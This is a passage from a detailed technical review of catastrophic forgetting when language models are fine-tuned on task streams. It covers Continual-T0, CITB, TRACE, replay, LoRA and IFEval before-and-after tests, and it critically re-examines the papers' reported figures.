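Scialom and colleagues did test unfamiliar tasks. They first trained the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 on a single new task (headlines, text simplification or haiku) while replaying none, 0.25% or 1% of the old data. The amount of replay made no difference to how well the model learned the new task. However, its accuracy on the 12 held-out datasets collapsed without replay, stayed almost stable with 0.25%, and didn't change with 1%.

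They then trained T0 models of two sizes on all eight new tasks in sequence, with 1% replay:

| Test | 3B before | 3B after | 11B before | 11B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out datasets | 48.2 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| T0's original training datasets | 49.8 | 47.9 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| Headlines that meet the constraint | 32.2 | 77.5 | 35.9 | 85.5 |
| Haiku | 34.2 | 60.4 | 31.6 | 65.8 |

The models learned the new tasks and lost little. The smaller model's 1.6-point drop on held-out datasets may be noise, since its accuracy varied between 46.6 and 48.9 from stage to stage and ended at 48.8 when the task order was reversed. LAMOL did far worse, scoring 33.6 on the held-out datasets.

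*Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (2023) supports this finding with an outside test, in which the released 3B model averaged 50.84 on 11 held-out datasets, compared with 51.43 for T0. The paper also describes an alternative approach that needs no old data. It trains a small separate module for each task and picks one for each request by comparing the request with stored examples. Adding modules for the eight new tasks lowered the held-out average only from 53.48 to 53.33.

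One percent replay used 1,000 examples from each of the 50 original datasets, which put about 50,000 old examples alongside 100,000 new ones. About a third of the training data at each stage was therefore old, and it covered a wide range of tasks, including classification and question answering.

The collapse without replay is good evidence that a model trained only on headlines stops answering other requests properly, but weaker evidence that it has lost the underlying skills, because of how the answers were scored. All the held-out datasets are classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. T0's developers had scored them by checking which permitted answer the model found most probable. Scialom and colleagues instead required the model's output to match the correct answer exactly, because the output is what a user would see.

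Scialom and colleagues ran the no-replay comparison only on single tasks. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained other models on five of the eight tasks in sequence, without replay. BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned model with 7.1 billion parameters, fell from 33.1 to 25.6 on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25, and from 48.8 to 33.1 on reading comprehension. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, lost less than LLaMA, but BLOOMZ lost more than its base model, BLOOM.

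The survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025) credits 1% replay with maintaining instruction-following across tasks. Scialom and colleagues' held-out datasets support a narrower claim because they cover only four kinds of classification. The headline constraint tests instruction-following more directly, but the model had trained on it.

### Combining instructions

A stronger test of instruction-following is whether a model can follow combinations of instructions it has never seen together. Continual-T0 had learned to put one required word in a headline. Scialom and colleagues asked it for headlines with two or three required words, and for tweets in a celebrity's style that contained a given word. It included a single required word in 77% of headlines, both of two words in about half, and all of three words in 40%. It included the given word in 46.4% of tweets, compared with 10.7%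 when the request didn't mention the word.

If the model handled each word separately and succeeded 77% of the time, it would include both of two words in 59% of headlines and all three in 46%. The observed rates are only slightly lower, so the model carried a learned constraint over to new requests, and combining constraints made each one only a little harder to satisfy. It could also write a haiku with a requested emotion, a constraint it had learned from a dialogue task. Given the topic "held my hand" and the emotion "faithful", it wrote about a hand held "through sickness and health".

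These experiments compare Continual-T0's results with and without the constraint in the request. They don't compare it with a model that learned the same tasks jointly, so they don't show whether learning in sequence made it easier or harder for the model to combine instructions.

### Is pre-training the source of the stability?

Scialom and colleagues also asked why replay worked so well. They repeated the stream with three other starting points: T5-3B, which is T0 before instruction tuning, the much smaller T5-small, and a network the size of T5-3B with random weights. Both pre-trained models kept most of what they learned. T5-3B met the headline constraint 89.4% of the time right after training on that task and 88.3% of the time at the end of the stream. For T5-small the figures were 67.8% and 64.8%. Scialom and colleagues conclude that the ability to learn continually comes from pre-training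 and doesn't depend on scale or instruction tuning.

The randomly initialized network is poor evidence for this conclusion because it had almost nothing to forget. It met the headline constraint only 0.1% of the time even when trained on nothing else. The comparison shows that the network needed pre-training to learn these tasks at all from the available data. The T5-3B and T5-small results are more informative because they show that a model without prior instruction tuning can also retain a stream of tasks, at least with replay. But Scialom and colleagues didn't report held-out scores for these models, so the experiment doesn't show what protects a model's ability to follow unfamiliar instructions.

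### CITB and plain sequential fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on longer streams, using a much smaller model, T5-small. They first trained it on 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a larger successor to Natural Instructions, with 100 examples each. The shorter stream had 19 dialogue tasks with 500 examples each. The longer stream added 19 varied tasks, such as toxic language detection and sentence ordering, and had 100 examples per task.

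Besides replay, they tried two penalties on changes to the weights. L2 treats all weights alike, while EWC penalizes changes to important weights more. They also tried A-GEM, which uses stored examples to block updates that would raise the loss on old tasks. These are the average ROUGE-L scores at the end of each stream, with the number of stored examples per task in brackets:

| Method | 19 tasks: stream | Initial | Held-out | 38 tasks: stream | Initial | Held-out |
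|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.5 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 30.5 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 35.7 | 38.6 | 32.3 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 35.9 |
| L2 | 35.6 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 41.1 | 34.9 |
| EWC | 34.5 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 34.0 |
| A-GEM (10) | 33.2 | 38.6 | 32.4 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 34.1 |
| Replay (10) | 38.4 | 42.7 | 32.4 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 30.1 |
| Replay (50) | 40.4 | 47.1 | 31.8 | not run | not run | not run |
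| Joint training | 42.1 | 44.7 | 32.8 | 44.9 | 44.6 | 33.9 |

Researchers usually include sequential fine-tuning as a lower bound. On the 19 dialogue tasks, it did about as well as L2, EWC and A-GEM, and only replay was clearly better. On the longer stream, it had the lowest final average of the methods in the table, only 4.3 points above the starting model, but it kept the most ability on held-out tasks.

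The longer stream covered many kinds of task, and training on it may have worked as instruction tuning even though the model learned the tasks one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also trained a T5-small that had skipped the initial 100 tasks. It scored only 16.5 on held-out tasks after the dialogue stream, but 31.2 after the longer one.

Sequential fine-tuning can also cause severe forgetting. In *InsCL*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B on 16 broad tasks assembled from 765 tasks in the same collection. Without replay, its final performance on earlier tasks was below 65% of what models trained on each task alone achieved. Replaying 200 random examples from each earlier task raised this by about 25 percentage points. LLaMA-7B is far larger than T5-small, so small model size can't explain severe forgetting. Task order also mattered a lot. Retention without replay, averaged over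 the whole stream, was 87.6% in one order and 73.8% in the reverse order.

### Does replay protect held-out tasks?

On the 19-task stream, replaying 50 examples per task raised the average on the initial tasks from 43.5 to 47.1, while the average on held-out tasks fell from 36.5 to 31.8. A model can score well on an initial task just by memorizing which kind of answer goes with a familiar instruction, but this doesn't help on a held-out task. Testing only on the initial tasks would therefore show an improvement and miss the decline in handling new requests.

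But replay didn't cause this particular drop. Sequential fine-tuning ended at 32.3 on the same stream, and the difference of 0.5 is within the variation between runs. Even joint training, which has no earlier stage to forget, ended at 32.8. Some of the loss must therefore come from what the models trained on, and dialogue made up about half of the joint training data.

The longer stream gives stronger evidence against replay. The model with replay scored 30.1 on held-out tasks, compared with 35.9 for sequential fine-tuning, and the standard deviations were only about half a point. It also scored below joint training (33.9). In Continual-T0, by contrast, replay preserved held-out accuracy.

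The amount and variety of replayed data may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues stored ten examples from each of the 100 initial tasks and added ten more for each new task. By the end of the stream, the model was training on 1,370 old examples and 100 new ones. It trained on the 1,000 examples from the initial tasks at all 38 stages, with up to 15 passes per stage. Continual-T0 had about 50,000 old examples and eight stages. A small model that trains on the same few examples hundreds of times can memorize them, which would raise its score on familiar tasks and make it less flexible on others. Zhang and colleagues think repeated training on stored examples explains why replay beat joint training on the initial tasks, but they didn't test whether it also caused the loss on held-out tasks.

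The models also started from different levels and were evaluated on different tests. Continual-T0's replay data included classification tasks, so the model kept training on short-label answers, the same format its held-out tests required. Zhang and colleagues used more varied held-out tasks and scored them with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit.

The results without replay are harder to reconcile. Continual-T0's held-out accuracy collapsed after one new task, yet T5-small kept nearly all of its held-out score through 38 tasks. The amount of training probably matters here too. Scialom and colleagues used up to 100,000 examples of one task, while Zhang and colleagues used 100 per task on the longer stream. When Zhang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 examples per task on the dialogue stream, forward and backward transfer declined at the higher numbers. They also used a learning rate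 of 0.00001, a hundredth of Scialom and colleagues' rate for the 3B model, though rates aren't directly comparable across model sizes and optimizers.

Whether replay helps can depend on which tasks are replayed. In the *Dynosaur* (2023) experiments, T5-3B trained on Super-NaturalInstructions in three stages, and the runs with replay added 50 tasks from the previous stage to the second and third. Without replay, the model's final score on unseen tasks was 43.3. Replaying the tasks whose instructions differed most from the current ones raised this to 44.8, but replaying the most similar ones lowered it to 41.0. Similar tasks add little variety, so they may narrow the training data further. But these differences are only one to two points on a single split of the tasks, and in the second stage all four ways of choosing tasks, including choosing similar ones, did better than no replay. A good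 choice for unseen tasks also isn't necessarily good for old tasks. In the *InsCL* experiments, replaying the most different instructions protected old tasks less well than replaying random examples.

Mok and colleagues trained on a stream of 500 tasks and report that their method, DynaInst, nearly matched joint training on 119 held-out tasks. DynaInst replays the old tasks that the model currently does worst on, and stores a mix of examples that are easy and hard for the model. It also penalizes overconfident predictions, so the result can't be attributed to replay alone.

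Later work on robots suggests another reason why replay may fail to preserve instruction-following. In *Beyond Expert Replay* (2026), a robot model learned a stove task, then trained on a cabinet task with some replay of the stove data. When given the stove instruction again, it pursued the cabinet goal in 47 of 50 trials in one test and 49 of 50 in another. The paper argues that this happens because two models can behave identically on all the training data, including the replayed examples, yet respond differently when an old instruction comes with a scene it was never paired with in training. Both models have the same training loss, so training doesn't favor the one that obeys. Replaying the same examples more often doesn't help, because it adds no new combinations of instruction and scene. A model may still generalize correctly, as Continual-T0 mostly did, but replay doesn't guarantee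 it.

Tests on other kinds of models have since repeated parts of Zhang and colleagues' findings. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares continual-learning methods for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on a standard set of images, CLIP had lost more of its ability on unrelated image sets under methods with replay than under methods without it. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that sequential fine-tuning with reinforcement learning preserved robot models' ability to do untrained tasks, often slightly better than joint training did. The paper hypothesizes that a changing series of tasks may keep a model from fitting any fixed set too closely. But reinforcement learning may itself cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, so this result doesn't confirm that sequential supervised training is safe.

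Held-out ability may be less fragile than performance on old tasks, even when replay doesn't help. Jin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Continually, Generalize Rapidly*, had already found that forgetting affected generalization less than it affected seen tasks. On Zhang and colleagues' longer stream, sequential fine-tuning also lowered performance more on the initial tasks (2.7 points) than on held-out tasks (0.6). On the dialogue stream, the losses were similar, at 4.9 and 4.2 points.

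### Do instructions themselves prevent forgetting?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the good results of sequential fine-tuning to detailed instructions. To test this, they repeated the longer stream with four kinds of prompt. One kind, which gave only bare task identifiers, worsened backward transfer from −2.8 to −30.3.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models didn't learn the tasks equally well. The average score right after each task's own stage follows from the final average and backward transfer. With the average score just before training on each task as a baseline, it's possible to calculate how much of the gain from training the model later lost:

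| Prompt | Before training on the task | Right after | End of stream | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier only | 10.0 | 43.4 | 13.9 | 88% |
| Definition | 21.7 | 44.7 | 38.0 | 29% |
| Definition and two good examples | 29.8 | 37.5 | 34.8 | 35% |
| The same, plus two bad examples | 28.1 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 36% |

With a definition and two good examples, the model gained less than 8 points from training, so it had little to lose. Its backward transfer looks better than that of the model with a definition alone (−6.9), but it kept a slightly smaller share of its gains and finished with a lower average. All three prompts with a definition still did far better than the identifier. The examples helped the model do tasks before it had trained on them, but they didn't visibly reduce forgetting.

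Definitions are also in the prompt at test time, so they could help even if they don't protect what a model has learned from being overwritten. An identifier such as "task565_circa_answer_generation" hints at the kind of output but gives little other information about the task. If later training breaks the link between the identifier and the right behavior, a model given only the identifier has no other way to tell what to do. A model given a definition can work out the task from it, even after forgetting its training on that task. Before the stream began, the model already averaged 30.5 on these tasks when given a definition and two examples.

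Working the task out again from the instruction can't easily explain the whole difference. If the model had forgotten everything it learned from a task's training data and relied only on the instruction, its score should have fallen back to roughly its level before training, losing the whole gain. With a definition, it lost only about a third of the gain. But the score before training may be too low a baseline, because later tasks in the stream often resembled earlier ones (11 of the 38 were dialogue generation). By the end, the model may have been better at following a definition for any task of that type, whether or not it remembered the specific task.

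The held-out results have the same problem. With identifiers, the model scored 2.8 on held-out tasks, which Zhang and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting of its initial abilities. But an unfamiliar identifier gives a model almost nothing to follow, so the score would have been very low even if training on the task stream had caused no forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues changed the training and test prompts together, so their ablation can't separate the two explanations. Changing only the test prompt would help. Researchers could train a model with identifiers, then test it on the old tasks with full definitions. If its scores recovered to well above those of a model never trained on these tasks, it must have retained much of what it learned but failed to use it when given only the identifier. If they didn't, it would be more likely that training with definitions had prevented the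 forgetting.

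## Task-stream experiments on chat models

A chat model has more abilities to lose from training on a task stream than T0 or T5-small. It can write an email, show its working in a maths problem and refuse a harmful request, and a developer who trains it to classify central bank statements wants it to keep these abilities. In *TRACE*, Wang and colleagues tested them as well as the tasks in the stream. Researchers still use the TRACE stream as a standard test, though some of the paper's conclusions don't match its tables.

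### TRACE's eight tasks

Wang and colleagues trained five models: LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2. Each task had 5,000 training examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA and with replay. The replay runs mixed in 10% of the earlier data and some general chat examples from a dataset called LIMA. For reference, the untrained models also attempted the tasks with six worked examples in the prompt. These are the final averages, with backward transfer in brackets:

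| Model | Full fine-tuning | Replay | LoRA | Untrained, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 48.7 (−8.3) | 55.5 (+2.6) | 12.7 (−45.7) | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 49.9 (−7.0) | 56.6 (+0.4) | 28.0 (−36.5) | 41.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 49.2 (−8.4) | 55.3 (+0.2) | 33.4 (−23.7) | 42.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.7 (−5.9) | 56.9 (+0.6) | 31.6 (−28.4) | 46.9 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 43.4 (−15.4) | 51.7 (+1.1) | 43.8 (−9.0) | 44.6 |

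(Despite the formula printed in the paper, these figures match the detailed score matrices only with division by seven, so they can be compared directly with those in *SAE-FD*.)

With replay, the models showed no forgetting on average. Full fine-tuning without replay lowered their scores by between 6 and 15 points. LoRA did far worse on four of the five models, and by the end of training all five LoRA models scored lower on the eight tasks than their untrained versions did when given six examples in the prompt.

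Much of the LoRA loss happened in the last stage, which trained the model to simplify German news. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's average on the first seven tasks fell from 34.0 to 9.2, with scores of zero on science questions and both arithmetic tasks. Zero is worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions, so the model had probably stopped answering in a form that the marking program accepts. The fully fine-tuned version improved slightly during the same stage, from 46.3 to 49.8.

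Wang and colleagues advise caution about using LoRA on a stream of tasks, but their LoRA runs also used ten times the learning rate of their full fine-tuning runs (0.0001 instead of 0.00001) and made more passes through the data (40 instead of 28, summed over the eight tasks). LoRA normally needs a higher learning rate, but the extra passes gave training on each new task more opportunity to overwrite what the model had learned from earlier ones.

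Other results for the same model on the same stream are much less extreme. *SAE-FD* reports a final average of 34.3 and backward transfer of −18.5 for sequential LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and a final average of 38.2 in another comparison. The paper notes that published results come from different settings, including different numbers of passes. Definitions of backward transfer also vary. *CRAFT* (2026) counts a task that improves as zero when it computes backward transfer on TRACE, so gains on one task can't offset losses on another. Final averages for nominally the same experiment range from 12.7 to 38.2, so a difference of a few points between papers means very little.

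### What happened to general ability

To illustrate the damage, the abstract of *TRACE* reports that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the results table and a detailed table in the appendix both give the model's starting score as 43.14%, so the fall was about 41 points rather than 27.

The text also says that full fine-tuning harms general ability more than LoRA does. That holds for only three of the five models. These are the average changes over six standard tests:

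| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | −2.6 | −7.0 | −2.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | −13.3 | −7.8 | −9.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | −2.8 | −5.3 | −2.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | −9.3 | −6.8 | −5.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | −2.9 | −1.8 | −2.9 |

(For the two Vicuna models under LoRA, the paper prints −5.13 and −6.18. The six scores give −5.31 and −6.81, so the digits were probably swapped.)

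Full fine-tuning and LoRA damaged different abilities. After full fine-tuning, every model scored between 2% and 4% on GSM8K, while the LoRA models still scored between 15% and 25%. Full fine-tuning did no real harm to reading comprehension, but LoRA lowered the scores of four of the five models by 11 to 17 points. An average over the six tests depends on how many of them resemble GSM8K, so neither method is safer for general ability as a whole.

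The maths scores probably fell in part because the models stopped showing their working. Two of the eight tasks are arithmetic problems whose reference answers are bare numbers, whereas GSM8K problems usually need several steps. Wang and colleagues tracked scores on a separate reasoning test through the stream, which rose after the science questions, whose answers include an explanation, and fell after the other tasks. Replay didn't help with maths, as LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 3.0% with it and 3.5% without. This makes sense if the replayed arithmetic answers were also bare numbers.

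Under full fine-tuning, the two 13-billion-parameter models lost 13 and 18 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the smaller versions lost less than 2. A change in answer style can't easily explain these losses, because Wang and colleagues scored MMLU by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

### Instruction-following and safety

When GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original models', all three training methods turned out to have weakened instruction-following, LoRA most of all. The paper gives these percentages for full fine-tuning and replay:

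| Training | Trained model wins | Tie | Original model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12 | 30 | 58 |
| Replay | 15 | 31 | 55 |

If a tie counts as half a win, the model trained without replay scores 27% and the one trained with replay scores about 30%, while an undamaged model would score around 50%. Replay recovered only about 3 points, even though it had removed all measurable forgetting of the eight tasks and its data included general chat examples. This is the most direct evidence in *TRACE* that keeping old tasks and keeping instruction-following are separate problems. Some of the lost comparisons may still come from answers that followed the instructions but were short or dull.

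Wang and colleagues conclude that training on ordinary tasks leaves safety largely unaffected. GPT-4 rated most pairs of answers to hateful requests as ties.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found the opposite on newer models. They trained with LoRA on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of a standard set of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 3.2%. Averaged over the four stages, the rates were 36.7% and 44.2%. They varied a lot between stages, and part of the increase was intended, because Bach and colleagues had put the general instructions first to make the models refuse less often. But an increase this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that harmless tasks don't affect safety. Bach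 and colleagues also link the damage to short answers. The training examples with the largest gradients were mostly classification and closed questions, which require much shorter answers than a chat model would normally write.

### Training on reasoning as well as answers

Training on the science questions seemed to preserve reasoning, so Wang and colleagues tried adding explanations to every task, a method they call reasoning-augmented continual learning. Experts wrote a prompt for each task and annotated three examples by hand, and GPT-4 then wrote reasoning for every training example. The researchers checked GPT-4's conclusions against the known answers and approved 94 of a sample of 100. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the tasks in sequence, as before, but with the reasoning included in the target output.

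The new method finished with an average score of 46.6 using 500 examples per task. Sequential fine-tuning reached 23.0 with the same number of examples and 48.7 with 5,000 per task. On GSM8K, the new method beat full fine-tuning by 12.7 points and replay by 13.2. It won 20% of the judged comparisons on instruction-following and lost 50%, which is better than both rows of the table above but still clearly worse than the original model.

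The gain from 23.0 to 46.6 overstates what reasoning adds. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained without reasoning and varied the number of passes through the same 500 examples. The final average was 23.7 after one pass, 22.0 after three and 39.1 after five. Compared with the five-pass result, the advantage of reasoning falls from almost 24 points to 7.5. Reasoning also makes each target much longer, so the model gets more training from each example.

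The benefit of reasoning was also uneven across tasks. When the model trained on all the tasks jointly, reasoning raised the average score from 52.3 to 58.2, but most of the gain came from one arithmetic task, which rose from 33% to 69%. Reasoning also didn't prevent sudden collapses. Accuracy on monetary policy fell from 47.6% to 0.2% after the Python stage, then recovered to 56.3% one stage later. Backward transfer with reasoning was −13.5, worse than the −8.3 of ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples.

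The smaller dataset may have affected general abilities as much as the reasoning did. Wang and colleagues say that fewer examples and training steps should limit the damage. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require comparing models trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps, with the reasoning removed from one set of examples.

### Task order and amount of data

Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on the stream's tasks in a second order. The final average dropped from 48.7 to 32.9, and backward transfer worsened from −8.3 to −22.1. Nearly all of the difference between the two orders comes from which task is last.

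In the second order, the stream ends with the science questions. That stage cut the model's score from 0.587 to 0 on monetary policy and from 0.470 to 0 on stance. If those two scores had held, the final average would have been about 46, close to the result in the original order. The science stage also wiped out the monetary policy score in the original order, but the score recovered over the three stages that followed. Final averages on TRACE therefore depend heavily on whether the last task leaves the model answering in a form that suits the other tasks.

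Task order may matter less when the tasks in a stream have similar answer formats. *MLLM-CTBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, trains LLaVA-1.5-7B on its stream in two orders. Backward transfer was −15.4 in one and −16.6 in the other, but the loss on art questions grew from 17 points to 24.

More data per task gave better final scores on TRACE. With five passes, the average was 39.1 for 500 examples per task, 40.4 for 1,000 and 48.7 for 5,000. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the tasks need at least 5,000 examples. In *CITB*, transfer declined as the number of examples grew. Both results can hold, because a model can learn each task better, forget more of it and still have a higher final score.

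Wang and colleagues changed the learning rate only when they also changed the training method, so their runs can't be used to separate the two effects.

### Does forgetting grow with model size?

Luo and colleagues asked this directly in their study of general abilities, which they first published in 2023 and revised in 2025. They trained BLOOMZ at four sizes on text simplification, empathetic dialogue, question writing, explanations and headlines, in that order. Each task had 100,000 examples and three passes. After every stage they tested the model on MMLU, six reasoning datasets and reading comprehension. Their measure of forgetting is the average percentage drop from the starting score over the five stages,

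$$\text{FG} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{R_0-R_m}{R_0}\times 100\%,$$

where $R_0$ is the score before the stream and $R_m$ the score after stage $m$, and they average it over the tests in each group.

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU before | MMLU after | Forgetting | Reading before | Reading after | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8 | 27.3 | 18.0% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7 | 30.1 | 24.3% |
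| 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3 | 31.4 | 27.6% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8 | 33.1 | 26.8% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that forgetting becomes more severe as models grow from 1 to 7 billion parameters. But every model ended close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing, so each lost nearly all of its accuracy above chance. The largest model lost the most because it started with the highest score, an explanation that Luo and colleagues also offer. The larger models still finished ahead of the smaller ones on reading comprehension and the reasoning datasets, so these results give a developer no reason to prefer a small model among the four.

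*TRACE* has stronger evidence that greater size can hurt. After full fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 41.9 on MMLU and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 46.4, although the larger model had started 8 points ahead. The larger Vicuna model also started ahead of the smaller one and finished behind it. The larger models' higher starting scores can't explain why they finished lower. The larger models stayed ahead under LoRA, and slightly ahead with replay. One possible reason for the reversal under full fine-tuning is that Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate for both sizes, and a rate that suits a smaller model can be too high for a larger one. The larger models forgot slightly less of the stream tasks themselves.

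By contrast, the more recent *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* finds that larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models forget less during instruction tuning. However, that tuning is a single stage of broad training, which is much gentler than five narrow stages. In *MLLM-CTBench*, Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 6.4 points on average, while the older LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 15.4, so the quality of the base model can matter more than its size. Together, these results don't support a general rule that forgetting grows or shrinks with model size.

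### Does earlier instruction tuning protect a model?

Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, forgot much less than LLaMA in Luo and colleagues' task stream: 18% against 35% on MMLU, 8% against 31% on reasoning, and 10% against 32% on reading comprehension. The two models started within about 3 points of each other, so unequal starting scores don't distort the comparison. Much of LLaMA's loss came in the first stage.

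This is reasonable evidence that varied instruction tuning protects a model, but some of the protection may come from familiar prompt wording. Luo and colleagues began every training prompt with the standard wording that Alpaca's developers had used. Alpaca had already been trained to respond to it, while LLaMA had to learn to answer instructions and to simplify text at the same time.

BLOOMZ lost more than BLOOM, but this is only weak evidence against such protection. BLOOMZ started well ahead on all three groups of tests and still finished slightly ahead on each, with 33.1 against 31.6 on reading comprehension, for example. Instruction tuning had raised its scores, and training on the task stream then removed most of the gain.

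Adding varied instructions during the stream also helped. When Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 Alpaca examples into the training data, LLaMA's accuracy on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 30%, compared with 26.8% without the extra data.

### Newer models

Models from 2024 and 2025 still forget in a stream. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, repeated TRACE with full fine-tuning on three of them:

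| Model | Backward transfer, no replay | With 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.9 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −10.9 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −17.1 | −5.4 |

I would give little weight to the two Qwen rows. In the paper, Qwen3-8B with replay scores exactly 0.40 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B with replay on six of the eight tasks, and the scores without replay follow almost the same pattern. Separate training runs on two different models would hardly ever produce that. The average printed for Qwen2.5-7B without replay is also 55.0, though its eight task scores average 57.7.

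The Llama scores have no such pattern. Replay raised Llama's final average from 50.8 to 58.3, and about two thirds of the gain came from the stance and monetary policy tasks. Without replay, the model classified only 23% of the stance examples correctly. Guessing among the three possible labels would give about 33%, so at least some of its answers probably weren't valid labels.

Models of similar age differed widely on Bach and colleagues' four-dataset stream. Backward transfer was +0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and −1.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, but −18.5 for Qwen3-4B, the newest and smallest of the three. Most of Qwen3-4B's loss came from training on multiple-choice medical questions, which cut its accuracy on school maths by 32.5 points. All three models were trained with LoRA, for one pass per dataset, so LoRA does not always cause the kind of collapse seen in *TRACE*. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is far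 better than under full fine-tuning on TRACE, but the streams are too different to show which method is safer.

The largest model tested on a public task stream appears to be the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It is one of several models in *Discovering Task-Specific Parameter via Adaptation-Aware Probing for Continual Fine-Tuning* (2026), whose method is also called TRACE. The short stream covers mathematics, medicine and code, in that order. In five comparisons, sequentially trained models averaged from 8.9 points lower to 0.3 points higher than jointly trained ones. The leading commercial models are much larger, and results from open models may not carry over to them.

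### When the instruction stays the same

In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, Li, Lomonaco and colleagues (November 2026) tested a kind of change that TRACE doesn't contain. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to turn requests about a computing network, such as a limit on how much data may enter the cloud, into settings for the program that runs the network. A simulator then applied the settings and measured how well they worked. A score of 0 means the settings were as good as the best found by search, and 1 means they were no better than the defaults.

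One stream introduced a new kind of request at each of eight stages. In the other, the same kinds of request came back while prices and capacities changed, so the right settings changed although the wording didn't. The table gives forgetting as the average rise on that scale from an earlier stage's best result, over two task orders:

| Stream | Sequential fine-tuning | Replay, 50 examples per stage |
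|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request | 0.23–0.26 | 0.03 |
| Same requests, new conditions | 0.67–0.70 | 0.06–0.07 |

Forgetting was almost three times as severe when the instruction didn't indicate which stage an example belonged to. This fits the idea that distinct instructions protect a model from forgetting by keeping the tasks separate. The conditions were still in the input, so the model could have learned to use them, and with replay it largely did. Without replay, training on each stage didn't require the model to use them.

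The errors on earlier requests included missing conditions and invented names for settings. A model that leaves out a condition the user stated fails to follow the instruction, and although the omission is a small difference in the output text, it can change what the network does.

Replay brought the model within 0.05 of one trained on all the stages together. The model also performed fairly well on rewordings it had never seen, with its average distance from the best settings rising from 0.29–0.33 to 0.37–0.38. But the experiment was small, with only 36 training situations per stage, so 50 stored examples may preserve much of the original data. Li and colleagues tested the model only on network requests, so it is unclear whether it could still follow other kinds of instructions.

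Newer work on TRACE has the same gap. Chen, Zhu and colleagues call preserving instruction-following the practically meaningful objective, but their main results are scores on the eight tasks. Ye, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, train three sizes of Qwen3 on the stream and give each task its own learned prompt, which requires knowing at test time which task a request belongs to. The instruction-vector study uses TRACE to separate lost knowledge from lost instruction-following, but no other later run of the stream seems to have tested instruction-following directly, with either a judge or IFEval.

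## Before-and-after tests of instruction-following

Outside the research on task streams, IFEval is now a common way to check how further training affects a chat model. Researchers run the test, train the model on something new and run the test again. Most of these studies use a single stage of training, so they measure the loss from one round but not how losses add up over many. The training data include raw documents, invented facts and translated instructions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the change in IFEval score ranges from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 2.

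### Fine-tuning on new documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, wanted to teach chat models new knowledge from plain text. They took each model once through one of two collections. KUP has 5,000 invented news-style passages about changes in the world, which contradict what the models already know. BioASQ has 3,226 biomedical documents. The models simply predicted the next token of each document, with no instructions or answers in the data. These are the IFEval scores, with the score of each model's purely pre-trained version for comparison:

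| Model | Pre-trained version | Chat model | After KUP | After BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 85.3 | 68.1 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 85.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

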